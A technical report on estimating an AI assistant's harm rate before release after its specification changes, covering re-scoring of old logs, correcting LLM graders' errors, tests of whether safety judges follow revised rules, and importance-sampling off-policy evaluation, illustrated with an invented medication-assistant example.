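# Estimating a Model's Harms Under a New Specification Before Deploying It

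## The question and the quantities involved

Pre-deployment harm estimation means estimating, before an AI system is released to the public, how often it would behave harmfully. This is more complicated when the developer has just rewritten the system's rules, because new rules can change both what the system does and what counts as harm. A reported 50% increase in violations could come from either change.

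The system's *specification* is the set of written rules for how a model should behave and what counts as a violation. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that leading developers around the world have begun to publish their specifications. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it covers the behaviour the company wants but leaves open how training produces it. The Model Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, defaults that they can, and sample replies marked as compliant or not. The *standard* is the part of a specification that defines what counts as harm and sets how much of it is acceptable.

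OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October 2025 update extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and the December one added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Another update followed on October 29, 2026. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), it reorganised the whole document and dropped most of the style rules. Dropping a style rule changes the specification but not the standard, so the length of a revision is a poor guide to how far the standard has moved. Other edits are harder to classify. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from a level no user can override to one that users can. On paper, an action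 that was a violation becomes permissible once the user waives the rule. However, Mowshowitz also reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the move made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

A model's behaviour doesn't necessarily change when its specification does. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version. OpenAI had explained in March that it usually aims the Spec up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind an update. Anthropic acknowledges much the same about the equivalent document for Claude in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Behaviour can also change before the text. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress on October 3, 2025, more than three weeks before the expanded mental-health guidance appeared in the Spec. And people sometimes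 assume that new wording has changed behaviour when it hasn't. After OpenAI unified its usage policies (the separate rules for customers) on October 29, 2025, rumours spread online that ChatGPT would now treat medical and legal questions differently, but The Decoder reported that its behaviour had stayed the same.

Releasing a revised system and counting the harms is often fine for a change of tone, but it may not be where errors are serious. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) call direct deployment of new decision rules "generally prohibitive" in fields like healthcare, because a poorly chosen rule hurts the people it is tried on. A change can cause problems even when its purpose is harmless. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, when users had already been talking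 to it for days. The company had meant only to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

### Policies, harm functions and harm rates

A *context*, x, is all the input the model responds to: the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any attached documents. A *response*, y, is the text the model produces or the action it takes, such as deleting a file. A *policy*, π, is the system's rule for choosing responses, and π(y|x) is the probability that it chooses response y in context x. The policy depends on the trained model, its instructions, and its settings. In this report, the word never means a written rule. The *logging policy*, π0, is the one that produced the recorded data, here the old assistant. The *target policy*, π1, is the one whose harm the evaluator wants to know.

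The *harm function* h(x,y) is the harm that a given standard assigns to response y in context x. In its simplest form it equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and its average over a group of similar cases is then the probability of a violation in that group. (A more elaborate version could count grave violations more heavily.) The *harm rate* is the average of the harm function over the contexts and responses that a policy produces:

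V(π,h) = E[h(x,y)] = Σx p(x) Σy π(y|x) h(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of conversations in which context x comes up. The formula gives the average score of the policy's responses over many contexts, with each context drawn as often as real users bring it up.

Research papers usually write this quantity with one argument. Vo and colleagues write it as V(π), which in their running example is a bank's average profit on loans. Profit means the same thing before and after the bank changes its lending rule, so the notation doesn't need to include the measure. A revised specification can change the measure itself, so the formula needs h as a separate argument.

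Because the harm rate weights contexts by p(x), evaluators need a representative sample of contexts to estimate it. OpenAI built its Model Spec Evals, a suite of test scenarios released in March 2026, to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with few examples. The scenarios do not occur in real proportions, so a model that complies in 87% of them does not necessarily break the rules in 13% of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from recent ChatGPT conversations drawn uniformly at random and leaves prompts chosen for their difficulty to other tests.

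With an old and a new policy, and an old standard h0 and a new one h1, three harm rates matter:

- V(π0,h0), old behaviour under the old standard, is the figure the developer has probably been reporting.
- V(π0,h1), old behaviour under the new standard, is what that figure becomes if nothing changes except the rules for scoring.
- V(π1,h1), new behaviour under the new standard, is what the developer would see after release if the mix of questions stayed the same.

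### The medication example

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines. Nine in ten questions are routine, such as whether to take a tablet with food. The rest are sensitive, such as those about the largest dose a person can survive or a combination of drugs that is dangerous for some patients. The assistant gives either a detailed answer or a cautious one, which withholds specifics and points to a pharmacist or an emergency line. The old policy gives detailed answers to 90% of routine questions and 50% of sensitive ones. The new policy keeps the routine share at 90% and cuts the sensitive share to 10%. The developer has also tightened the standard, so every kind of case now has a higher probability of violation.

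| Case | Share of questions | Detailed, old policy | Detailed, new policy | Harm, old standard | Harm, new standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.2% for either answer | 1% for either answer |
| Sensitive | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% if detailed, 1% if cautious | 20% if detailed, 2% if cautious |

The numbers are invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate most of them. Fixing them in advance gives every method a right answer to aim at. The three harm rates follow directly:

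| Quantity | From routine cases | From sensitive cases | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(π0,h0) | 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.18% | 0.1 × (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%) = 0.55% | 0.73% |
| V(π0,h1) | 0.9 × 1% = 0.90% | 0.1 × (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%) = 1.10% | 2.0% |
| V(π1,h1) | 0.9 × 1% = 0.90% | 0.1 × (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%) = 0.38% | 1.28% |

The assistant has become safer under either standard, but a manager who compares last year's harm rate of 0.73% with this year's 1.28% will conclude that it has become three quarters more harmful. Applying the stricter new standard to the old behaviour adds 1.27 percentage points, and the change in behaviour then subtracts 0.72. If the behaviour is changed first, the rate under the old standard falls by 0.36 points to 0.37%, and the new standard then adds 0.91. In both orders the change in behaviour lowers the rate and the new standard raises it, but the amounts differ,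 so a report that splits a change this way should give the order it used.

The revision changed the assistant's behaviour only on sensitive questions, but routine questions account for 0.90 points of the final 1.28% harm rate. If the developer had made the assistant cautious in every sensitive case, the harm rate would still have been 1.10%. A developer who looked only at sensitive questions would miss most of the remaining violations.

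Comparisons of this mixed kind occur in practice. When OpenAI ran its evaluation suite on six of its models, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o, one of the older ones, to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI expected some of the rise because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained, though elsewhere it called that effect small. The 72% measures GPT-4o's behaviour against a newer standard than the text in force when OpenAI trained it. Measuring the effect would require scoring the same responses against that earlier text.

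In the same example, a live trial would need about 4,900 conversations with each assistant to distinguish a 2.0% violation rate from a 1.28% rate, using the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 60 violations would reach users of the new assistant before the developer had an answer, and more if the new policy turned out worse than hoped.

### What the evaluator can run, grade and see

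How hard it is to arrive at 1.28% without such a trial depends on what the evaluator can do with the new policy. In the worst case, the evaluator cannot run it at all. An outside auditor may have records of old conversations but no access to the new model. In lending or medicine, running a policy means acting on people. The developer may also have drafted the revision but not yet trained a model on it, in which case even the 10% share of detailed answers is only what the developer hopes training will produce. The evaluator then has only logs from π0 and some description of π1, and has to infer the results of choices that the old policy made less often. In the medication logs, cautious answers to sensitive questions make up 5% of all conversations, while the new policy would produce 9%. Estimating a target policy's results from another policy's data is called *off-policy evaluation*. Its basic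 tool is the importance weight, which makes each logged case count for more or less to correct for this difference in frequency.

The problem is often easier for language models because the developer can run the new policy before deploying it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that standard off-policy evaluation assumes nobody can run the target policy, whereas generating text is cheap and expert grading is expensive. A developer with a finished model can run it on ten thousand stored questions without showing the replies to any user. (Agents that send emails or alter databases are harder to run in private. Williams and colleagues found that simulating such tools realistically was a central difficulty.) The developer then needs a *grader*, a person or model that decides whether a response violates a standard. A language model grades faster than an expert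 such as a pharmacist but has biases. The evaluator therefore has to learn from a small expert-graded sample how the grading model's verdicts relate to the expert's, and then check that the relation still holds for the new policy's responses.

Landesberg and Narayan compared five policies on 4,961 prompts, and the usual 95% confidence intervals, computed from raw scores by a cheap model, contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Such graders often favour long, elaborate answers whatever their quality. Suppose that, on the sensitive medication questions, a grader flags violations in only 5% of the detailed answers, where the true figure is 20%, and in 8% of the cautious ones, where it is 2%. Even if it grades the routine cases correctly, the old policy scores 1.55% and the new one 1.67%, so the developer rejects the safer assistant. A grader that missed exactly half of the violations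 in every kind of case would give 1.0% for the old policy and 0.64% for the new one, which are both wrong but in the right order. Landesberg and Narayan therefore separate ranking policies, which only requires the errors to preserve their order, from estimating levels, which a developer who must stay under a fixed limit needs to do and which requires the errors to average out to zero.

In the benchmark by Williams and colleagues, a GPT-5 model produced the expensive, trusted labels. The experiment tests how well a cheaper judge can stand in for a more expensive one, and it doesn't measure consequences for people. Those consequences would remain unmeasured even if the evaluator could run the new policy and grade every response without error, because breaking a rule is not the same as hurting someone. A pharmacist can certify that an answer about doses broke the rule without knowing whether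 the person who asked took the tablets. Most violations may hurt nobody, because the reader was a nurse, was just curious, or ignored the advice. A fully compliant answer can also do harm if someone who needed a plain warning got a referral and gave up. Williams and colleagues are careful to present their rates as the outputs of fixed grading procedures, applied to the last reply in a conversation.

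Connecting violations with injuries takes evidence from outside the conversation, such as follow-up with users or hospital records, which more grading cannot provide. Fewer violations may not mean fewer injuries, even though the two usually go together. Landesberg and Narayan cite the *surrogate paradox* from medical statistics, in which a treatment improves a measure that correlates with health but makes patients worse off. In the medication example, h is always the probability of a violation. The harm rate went from 0.73% to 2.0% even though the assistant had given exactly the same answers to the same people, so any resulting injuries were also the same.

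## Scoring past behaviour against the new standard

The easiest new figure to obtain is V(π0,h1), the harm rate of the old behaviour under the new standard, because the evaluator doesn't need the new model at all. The audit has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of logged conversations and leave the old responses exactly as they are.
2. Grade every response under the old standard and again under the new one. (Reusing the original grades is risky, since a different grader may have produced them.)
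3. Count how many cases change label, and in which direction.

Suppose the evaluator does this with 10,000 conversations from the old medication assistant. The totals under each standard come from the harm rates in the earlier example, but the overlap between them is invented.

| Case | Logged | Violation under both | Under old only | Under new only | Under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 12 | 6 | 78 | 8,904 |
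| Sensitive, detailed answer | 500 | 44 | 6 | 56 | 394 |
| Sensitive, cautious answer | 500 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 487 |
| All | 10,000 | 58 | 15 | 142 | 9,785 |

The answers include 73 violations under the old standard (0.73%) and 200 under the new one (2.0%). The net rise of 127 is 142 new violations minus 15 answers that violated only the old standard, perhaps because it required every answer to mention a pharmacist and the new one doesn't. Someone should read those 15, because they show what the revision now permits, possibly by accident. More than half of the 142 new violations are answers to routine questions, which the people who drafted the new standard may not have intended either.

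Grading the same responses twice also makes the comparison more precise. The rise of 1.27 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.12 points. The standard error would have been 0.16 points if the evaluator had graded a separate sample of 10,000 under each standard, because random variation in which conversations were sampled would then have affected the two rates independently.

### Relabelling a reference set

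Pinterest uses a version of this audit when it revises its content rules, as *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes. The company keeps a "golden set" of posts labelled by trained specialists. After an update, the specialists relabel the same posts under the new rules. The company keeps both sets of labels and draws a diagram in which bands of varying width connect the old labels to the new. Pinterest calls the difference the "policy delta", using "policy" to mean a written rule. Its staff can see the size and direction of the change before they alter any moderation system.

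Pinterest then tests its human and automated graders against the new labels only. Tian and colleagues argue that this is enough to detect regressions, since a grader that has become worse at rules still in force will score lower overall. But a grader could improve on the changed rules and get worse on the unchanged ones without changing its total score, so it seems safer to report scores for the two sets of rules separately.

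Pinterest's golden set, like OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, doesn't contain cases in their real proportions. Pinterest deliberately includes many rare and borderline cases, and it uses a model to find posts unlike those already in the set. This helps specialists see where a new rule applies, but it distorts the share of labels that change. In the medication example, the new standard raises the violation rate by 0.8 points on routine questions and 5.5 points on sensitive ones. A reference set with equal numbers of each would show a rise of 3.15 points. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 90% routine and 10% sensitive, gives a rise of 1.27 points.

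A revision can change many labels. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report on 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, which 20 expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk for stirring up antagonism between men and women. Revised rules, including detailed exemptions, changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or one in five. That share may be higher than usual because the dataset exists to study rule changes.

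### Whether graders follow a changed rule

Most developers will want a language model, not specialists, to do the second round of grading. The grader has to work out what a response contains and how serious it is, then apply the standard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) explicitly separates these two steps. A revision changes only the standard, but the grader may keep applying the one it learned in training.

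For example, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the moderation task and tested it before and after the rule change. Averaged over the four risk levels, its precision (the share of its labels that were right) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall (the share of true cases it found) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Their own system, which labels a post by a vote among similar past cases, lost less than two points on either measure. However, those past cases had updated labels, so the system still depended on the relabelling described above.

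A grader that takes its rules from a prompt should adapt more easily. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by giving graders records of AI agents at work and changing only the text of the rules. Some rewrites kept the meaning but turned active sentences into passive ones, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved six properties, such as the scope of the rule and how much risk counts as a violation. Graders sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, so the researchers also reran the original prompts and subtracted this variation.

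For four small, cheap models, the harmless rewrites changed 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the noise. Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four, and changed 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2. In one case, an agent republished public-health material, and DeepSeek judged this safe on three runs but unsafe after the rewrite with synonyms. The rewrites had no effect beyond noise on GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger OpenAI model.

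Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict version of the rules with a lenient one. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. They conclude that graders respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. That seems too harsh, because the smallest response to the real change was more than three times the largest response to a cosmetic one.

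The size of the graders' response to the real change is more worrying. The four small graders judged cases under two rules, one telling them to lean towards unsafe when in doubt and the other towards safe. Each case also had two human labels, one from a strict protocol and one from a lenient one. Where the human labels agreed, the graders still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts between rules. If the human labels are right, one of the two verdicts in each changed case is wrong. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the human protocols were not the same texts as the graders' rules. Still, an audit with such a grader could get the direction of a revision's effect right but badly exaggerate its size.

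A grader's verdicts can also vary when the rules stay the same. Two identical runs of GPT-5.6-sol gave different verdicts on 6.3% of cases. At that rate, 630 of the 10,000 medication conversations would change label through noise alone, compared with 157 that change because of the new standard. Questions about tablets are probably easier to grade than the records in this experiment, so the true noise may be much lower, but an evaluator can measure it by first grading the logs twice under the old standard. Version numbers and dates are also worth removing from the text the grader sees. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant notes of that kind to the rules, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed (noise included), mostly from safe to unsafe.

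A better test checks whether the grader changes its verdict on the right cases. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a test for images, called PolicyShiftBench. It pairs 265 images with 28 sets of rules to make 2,000 cases. A nude image might be acceptable under rules for medical education and forbidden under rules for a family service. The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same image but different correct verdicts, and a grader gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A grader that blocks everything scores zero. On the more common F1 score, which combines precision and recall, that grader would get 67 out of 100 if half the cases were violations.

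| Grader | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a specialised safety model, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never follows a change in the rules. The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on matched pairs of rules for the same image, starting from a general-purpose model with a Policy Shift Score of 4.8. So graders can learn to follow changed rules, but a grader with a good F1 or specialised safety training may still fail to do so.

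In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested graders on text and images posted by users of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, also did badly here, with an F1 of 0.14 on a random sample, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Giving it Bluesky's full rules didn't close the gap. General models flagged roughly half as many posts when they had enforcement details as when they had only short definitions of each harm. A developer who gives the grader a summary of the new specification may therefore get a much higher violation rate than the full text would produce.

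A specialised classifier may still be usable after a revision. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) adapt one without retraining it. They use examples labelled under the deployer's rules to train two small statistical models on the classifier's internal activations. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the probability is above one half, the system reverses the verdict.

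The method raised agreement with the deployer's rules in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets. The largest gain was from 78.7% to 92.0% and the smallest from 93.2% to 94.5%. The method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. The reference labels came from another language model, GPT-5-Nano, though it agreed well with human annotators.

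One of Sandoval and Topcu's experiments resembles a specification change. They added a clause under which agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had not been trained on such a rule. On one dataset, they caught violations of it about twelve points less often than violations of the rules they knew, and the correction reduced the gap to under two points. Some gap remained on the other dataset. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one clause, and the method needs fresh labels and access to the classifier's internals.

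It can also make an estimated harm rate less accurate. In the combination with the largest gain, the system wrongly flagged 8.8% of safe items, up from 1.8%. That may be a good tradeoff in a dataset with a lot of unsafe content, but in the medication logs, where 2% of responses are violations, false alarms would outnumber real violations by more than four to one.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

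If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct for them. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

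flagged rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails when the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because true and false cases are then equally likely to be flagged and a flag carries no information.

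In the medication example, the old assistant's true harm rate under the new standard is 2%. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% of all responses and mistakenly flags 0.01 × 98% = 0.98%, for a total of 2.88%. The correction gives (2.88% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 2%. Without it, the evaluator would overstate the harm rate by almost half, even though the grader is right about 99% of the time.

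The trouble is that the evaluator has to estimate the false-positive rate, and when violations are rare the answer depends heavily on it. With 2.88% flagged and a sensitivity of 95%:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.52% |
| 1% (correct) | 2.00% |
| 1.5% | 1.48% |
| 2% | 0.95% |
| 3% | −0.13% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity halves the estimate, and an error of two makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the evaluator assumed a sensitivity of 85% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.24%.

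An estimate of the grader's false-positive rate can easily be off by one percentage point. Suppose experts check 500 acceptable responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged 5 of them. The estimated rate is 1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.7%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating this kind of error for one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

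False-positive rates above 1% are common in practice. In the random Bluesky posts, 2.7% were unsafe. Only 55% of Gemini 3.5's flags and 31% of GPT-5.6's flags were correct, which implies false-positive rates of about 1.5% and 3.6%. Counting GPT-5.6's flags would have given a violation rate of about 5%, nearly double the true one. Some harms are far rarer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A grader for such messages with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

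No correction can help if the grader misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula returns zero at best.

Comparing the two standards is easier than estimating either rate alone, provided the grader makes mistakes equally often under both. The false-positive rate then cancels when one flagged rate is subtracted from the other, and the evaluator only has to divide the difference by 0.94. But applying a new standard is a new task, in which the grader can make new kinds of mistakes. If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2% under the new standard and the evaluator still used 1%, the revision's effect would appear to be 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.27. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the grader's errors under the new standard too, and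 include the uncertainty in those measurements when estimating the difference. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval that included zero.

For rare harms, it may be simpler to have experts check every flagged response. In 10,000 medication conversations, they would read 288 responses and confirm 190 as violations. This removes the false positives and shows that the harm rate in the sample is at least 1.9%. To estimate how many violations the grader missed, the experts can read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses. If they find no violations, the misses probably add no more than 0.3 points. This method requires about 1,300 expert judgements, far fewer than grading everything by hand, and doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere.

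### What the old logs leave out

The 2.0% figure describes answers the old assistant has already given. Even with perfect grading, it doesn't measure how much training or new instructions would change them. For the October 2025 retraining of GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI built new mental-health evaluations and ran both the August and October versions of the model on them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, compliance rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis-related prompts and from 77% to 91% on suicide-related prompts. Grading only the August model's responses would have produced the 27% and the 77%. Those scores would have been useful for showing that psychosis needed more work, but they could not have shown whether the retraining would succeed.

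Re-scoring also can't find mistakes that only the new model makes. A model that has learned to be cautious about drug doses might also start to withhold the emergency number. If the old model never did this, its logs contain no examples of it.

Sometimes the old logs don't contain the facts that a new rule depends on. If the revised standard treats users under 18 differently and the developer never recorded ages, many responses can't be given a definite label. A rule about drug combinations raises the same problem when nobody asked what else the person was taking. Some risks also build up gradually, and OpenAI notes that the signs can be subtle and spread across messages. Reviewers may miss these signs if the log stores each exchange separately, even if it keeps the full text.

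A grader that has to answer yes or no will guess in such cases. Allowing a third answer, "cannot tell", and reporting a range is better. If 200 responses in the 10,000 medication conversations definitely violate the new standard, and another 40 would violate it only if the user was a minor, the harm rate in the sample is between 2.0% and 2.4%, and more grading won't narrow that range.

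## Estimating a new policy's harm from old logs

Re-scoring gives 2.0%, the old assistant's harm rate. An evaluator who cannot run the new assistant can often estimate its harm rate from the same logs, as long as the two assistants give the same kinds of answers and differ only in how often they give each kind. The old medication assistant gave cautious answers to 500 of the 1,000 sensitive questions in the log, and the new one would give them to 900. If the evaluator counts each logged cautious answer 1.8 times and each detailed one 0.2 times, the weighted log has the new assistant's proportions. This method is *importance sampling*, often called inverse propensity scoring in papers on recommender systems.

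### Reweighting the log

The harm rate of the target policy is

V(π1,h) = Σx p(x) Σy π1(y|x) h(x,y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π0(y|x) leaves the sum unchanged:

V(π1,h) = Σx p(x) Σy π0(y|x) × [π1(y|x) / π0(y|x)] × h(x,y)

This is now an average over the old policy's responses, with each harm multiplied by the importance weight w(x,y) = π1(y|x)/π0(y|x). In short,

E over π1 of h(x,y) = E over π0 of w(x,y) h(x,y)

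The log is a sample from π0, so the evaluator can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over its n cases:

ordinary estimate = (1/n) Σi wi hi

For the medication log, graded under the new standard, the calculation is:

| Case | Logged | Violations | Weight | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Sensitive, detailed answer | 500 | 100 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 20 |
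| Sensitive, cautious answer | 500 | 10 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 18 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | | 128 |

Dividing 128 by 10,000 gives the correct 1.28%. The weights account only for the change in behaviour, so the grades must reflect the new standard. Using the old grades with the same weights gives V(π1,h0), which is 0.37%.

The estimate is also precise, with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, about the same as 10,000 live conversations with the new assistant would give. The estimated improvement of 0.72 points has a standard error of 0.08 points, compared with 0.18 in a live trial with 10,000 conversations for each assistant. The error is smaller because routine conversations have a weight of 1 and cancel out of the comparison. Reweighting is this precise here because the revision changes one choice in a tenth of conversations and no weight exceeds 1.8.

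In theory the weights average 1, but in a finite log they usually miss it slightly. Suppose that in a log of 1,000 conversations, the 100 sensitive questions happened to receive 45 detailed answers and 55 cautious ones. The weights then add up to 900 + 9 + 99 = 1,008. The ordinary estimator still divides by 1,000, so if it puts violations at 1.26%, it puts compliant answers at 99.54%, and the two add up to 100.8%. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

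self-normalised estimate = Σi wi hi / Σi wi

This has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows, but it usually varies less from sample to sample.

*A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) compares the ordinary and self-normalised weighted estimators with a third, which averages the outcomes of each action separately and then combines the averages in proportion to how often the new policy takes each action. The third did best when an action always had the same outcome. The ordinary estimator was close to optimal when outcomes were very noisy compared with their average, and the self-normalised one fell in between. Rare violations are noisy in this sense, so the result favours the two weighted estimators for harm rates.

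### What the log has to contain

Importance sampling rests on four assumptions, and each one requires something of the log.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Overlap | In every kind of context, the old policy sometimes gave each kind of answer that the new one would give |
| Known probabilities | The probability that each policy gives each logged response |
| No unrecorded confounders | A record of everything that affected both the choice of response and the harm |
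| Stable contexts and harm function | Questions in the proportions expected after release, and one standard for all the grades |

Vo and colleagues treat the third assumption as standard in this field and study a case where the fourth fails because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. Later sections discuss problems with both assumptions.

Without overlap, the log is missing cases that weighting can't restore. If the old assistant had given detailed answers to all 1,000 sensitive questions, each would get a weight of 0.1, and the ordinary estimate would be 1.10%. That is 0.18 percentage points too low, because the log contains no cautious answers to those questions. The average weight would be 0.91 instead of 1, which is one warning sign. A language model that always picks the most probable next word creates this problem in every context, because it can give only one answer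 in each.

In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) offer a partial remedy for rules that switch between actions at a threshold. If an assistant becomes cautious whenever a risk score exceeds 0.7, questions that score 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike but get different answers, so comparing them shows the effect of caution. The researchers applied this to coupon offers at the online marketplace Mercari and predicted that sending coupons to more customers would bring in more than it cost. The method assumes that the difference between two actions' effects is the same in every case. If it isn't, the comparison holds only near the threshold, and the most dangerous questions are probably far above it.

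Logs from several older versions can also improve overlap. Suppose half of a log comes from an assistant that was cautious on 50% of sensitive questions and half from one that was cautious on 5%. A cautious answer from the second assistant would normally get a weight of 0.9/0.05 = 18. Nedelec and colleagues prove that dividing instead by the average probability across the versions never increases the variance. Here that average is 27.5%, which gives every cautious answer a weight of about 3.3.

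The second assumption is often hard to meet. To find π1(y|x) for a logged answer, a developer can feed the text through the new model and read off the probability of each word. Without a finished model, the developer has to guess π1. If training reduced detailed answers to 30% of sensitive questions instead of 10%, the harm rate would be 1.64%.

The old probabilities may also be missing, in which case evaluators have to estimate them. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025) trains random forests, a common kind of statistical model, to stand in for a company's payment rules. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs of 23 sessions with an AI health coach to estimate how often the coach chose each tool and each style of reply. The estimates differed from the observed frequencies by an average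 of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for styles. With a 16-point error, an evaluator might think the old medication assistant was cautious on 34% of sensitive questions when the true share was 50%, and would then give those answers a weight of 2.6 instead of 1.8.

Yet Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the old policy's probabilities from the same log often gave a smaller error than using the true ones. In the log with 45 detailed and 55 cautious answers, the true probabilities were 50% each, but weights based on the observed shares of 45% and 55% correct for this chance imbalance and add up to exactly 1,000. The gain depends on a suitable model of the old policy, since one that fits the log too closely can make the estimate noisier.

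### Conversations and long responses

The derivation extends to conversations and to agents that take several steps. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the policy's probabilities for its own responses and the environment's probabilities for everything else, such as the user's next question or the output of a tool. If the environment reacts to a given response in the same way under both policies, its probabilities cancel, and the weight is a product of the policies' ratios:

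w = Πt π1(yt|st) / π0(yt|st)

Here st is everything that happened before response yt. A conversation with three sensitive questions has a weight of 1.8³, or about 5.8, if all three answers are cautious, and 0.2³, or 0.008, if all three are detailed.

A language model also builds each response in steps, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the new model's probability for every token of a 200-token answer is 1.05 times the old model's. The weight is then 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If every ratio were 0.95, the weight would be about 0.00004. Small changes in how the model words its answers, unrelated to safety, can therefore make one answer outweigh thousands of others. The next section covers how this affects an estimate.

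Evaluators can multiply fewer ratios when they grade steps separately. Later responses cannot affect a violation that has already happened, so a violation in the first answer needs only the first ratio. Evaluators can also compare broader choices, as in the health-coaching study, which weights each turn by the coach's choice of tool and style and ignores the exact words. The study explicitly doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of long-term results, because treating turns separately ignores how one reply affects the rest of the conversation. The weights of 0.2 and 1.8 in the medication example also ignore exact wording, so they are correct only if the new assistant's detailed answers are as risky, on average, as the old one's.

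### Predicting harm with a model

The *direct method* doesn't use weights. The evaluator fits a model ĥ(x,y) to the graded log that predicts the harm of a response in a given context, then averages the predictions over the responses that the new policy would give:

direct estimate = (1/n) Σi Σy π1(y|xi) ĥ(xi,y)

The estimate doesn't use the old policy's probabilities, so the logs don't need to include them. If the new model can generate responses, the evaluator can use a sample of them instead of the model's exact probabilities.

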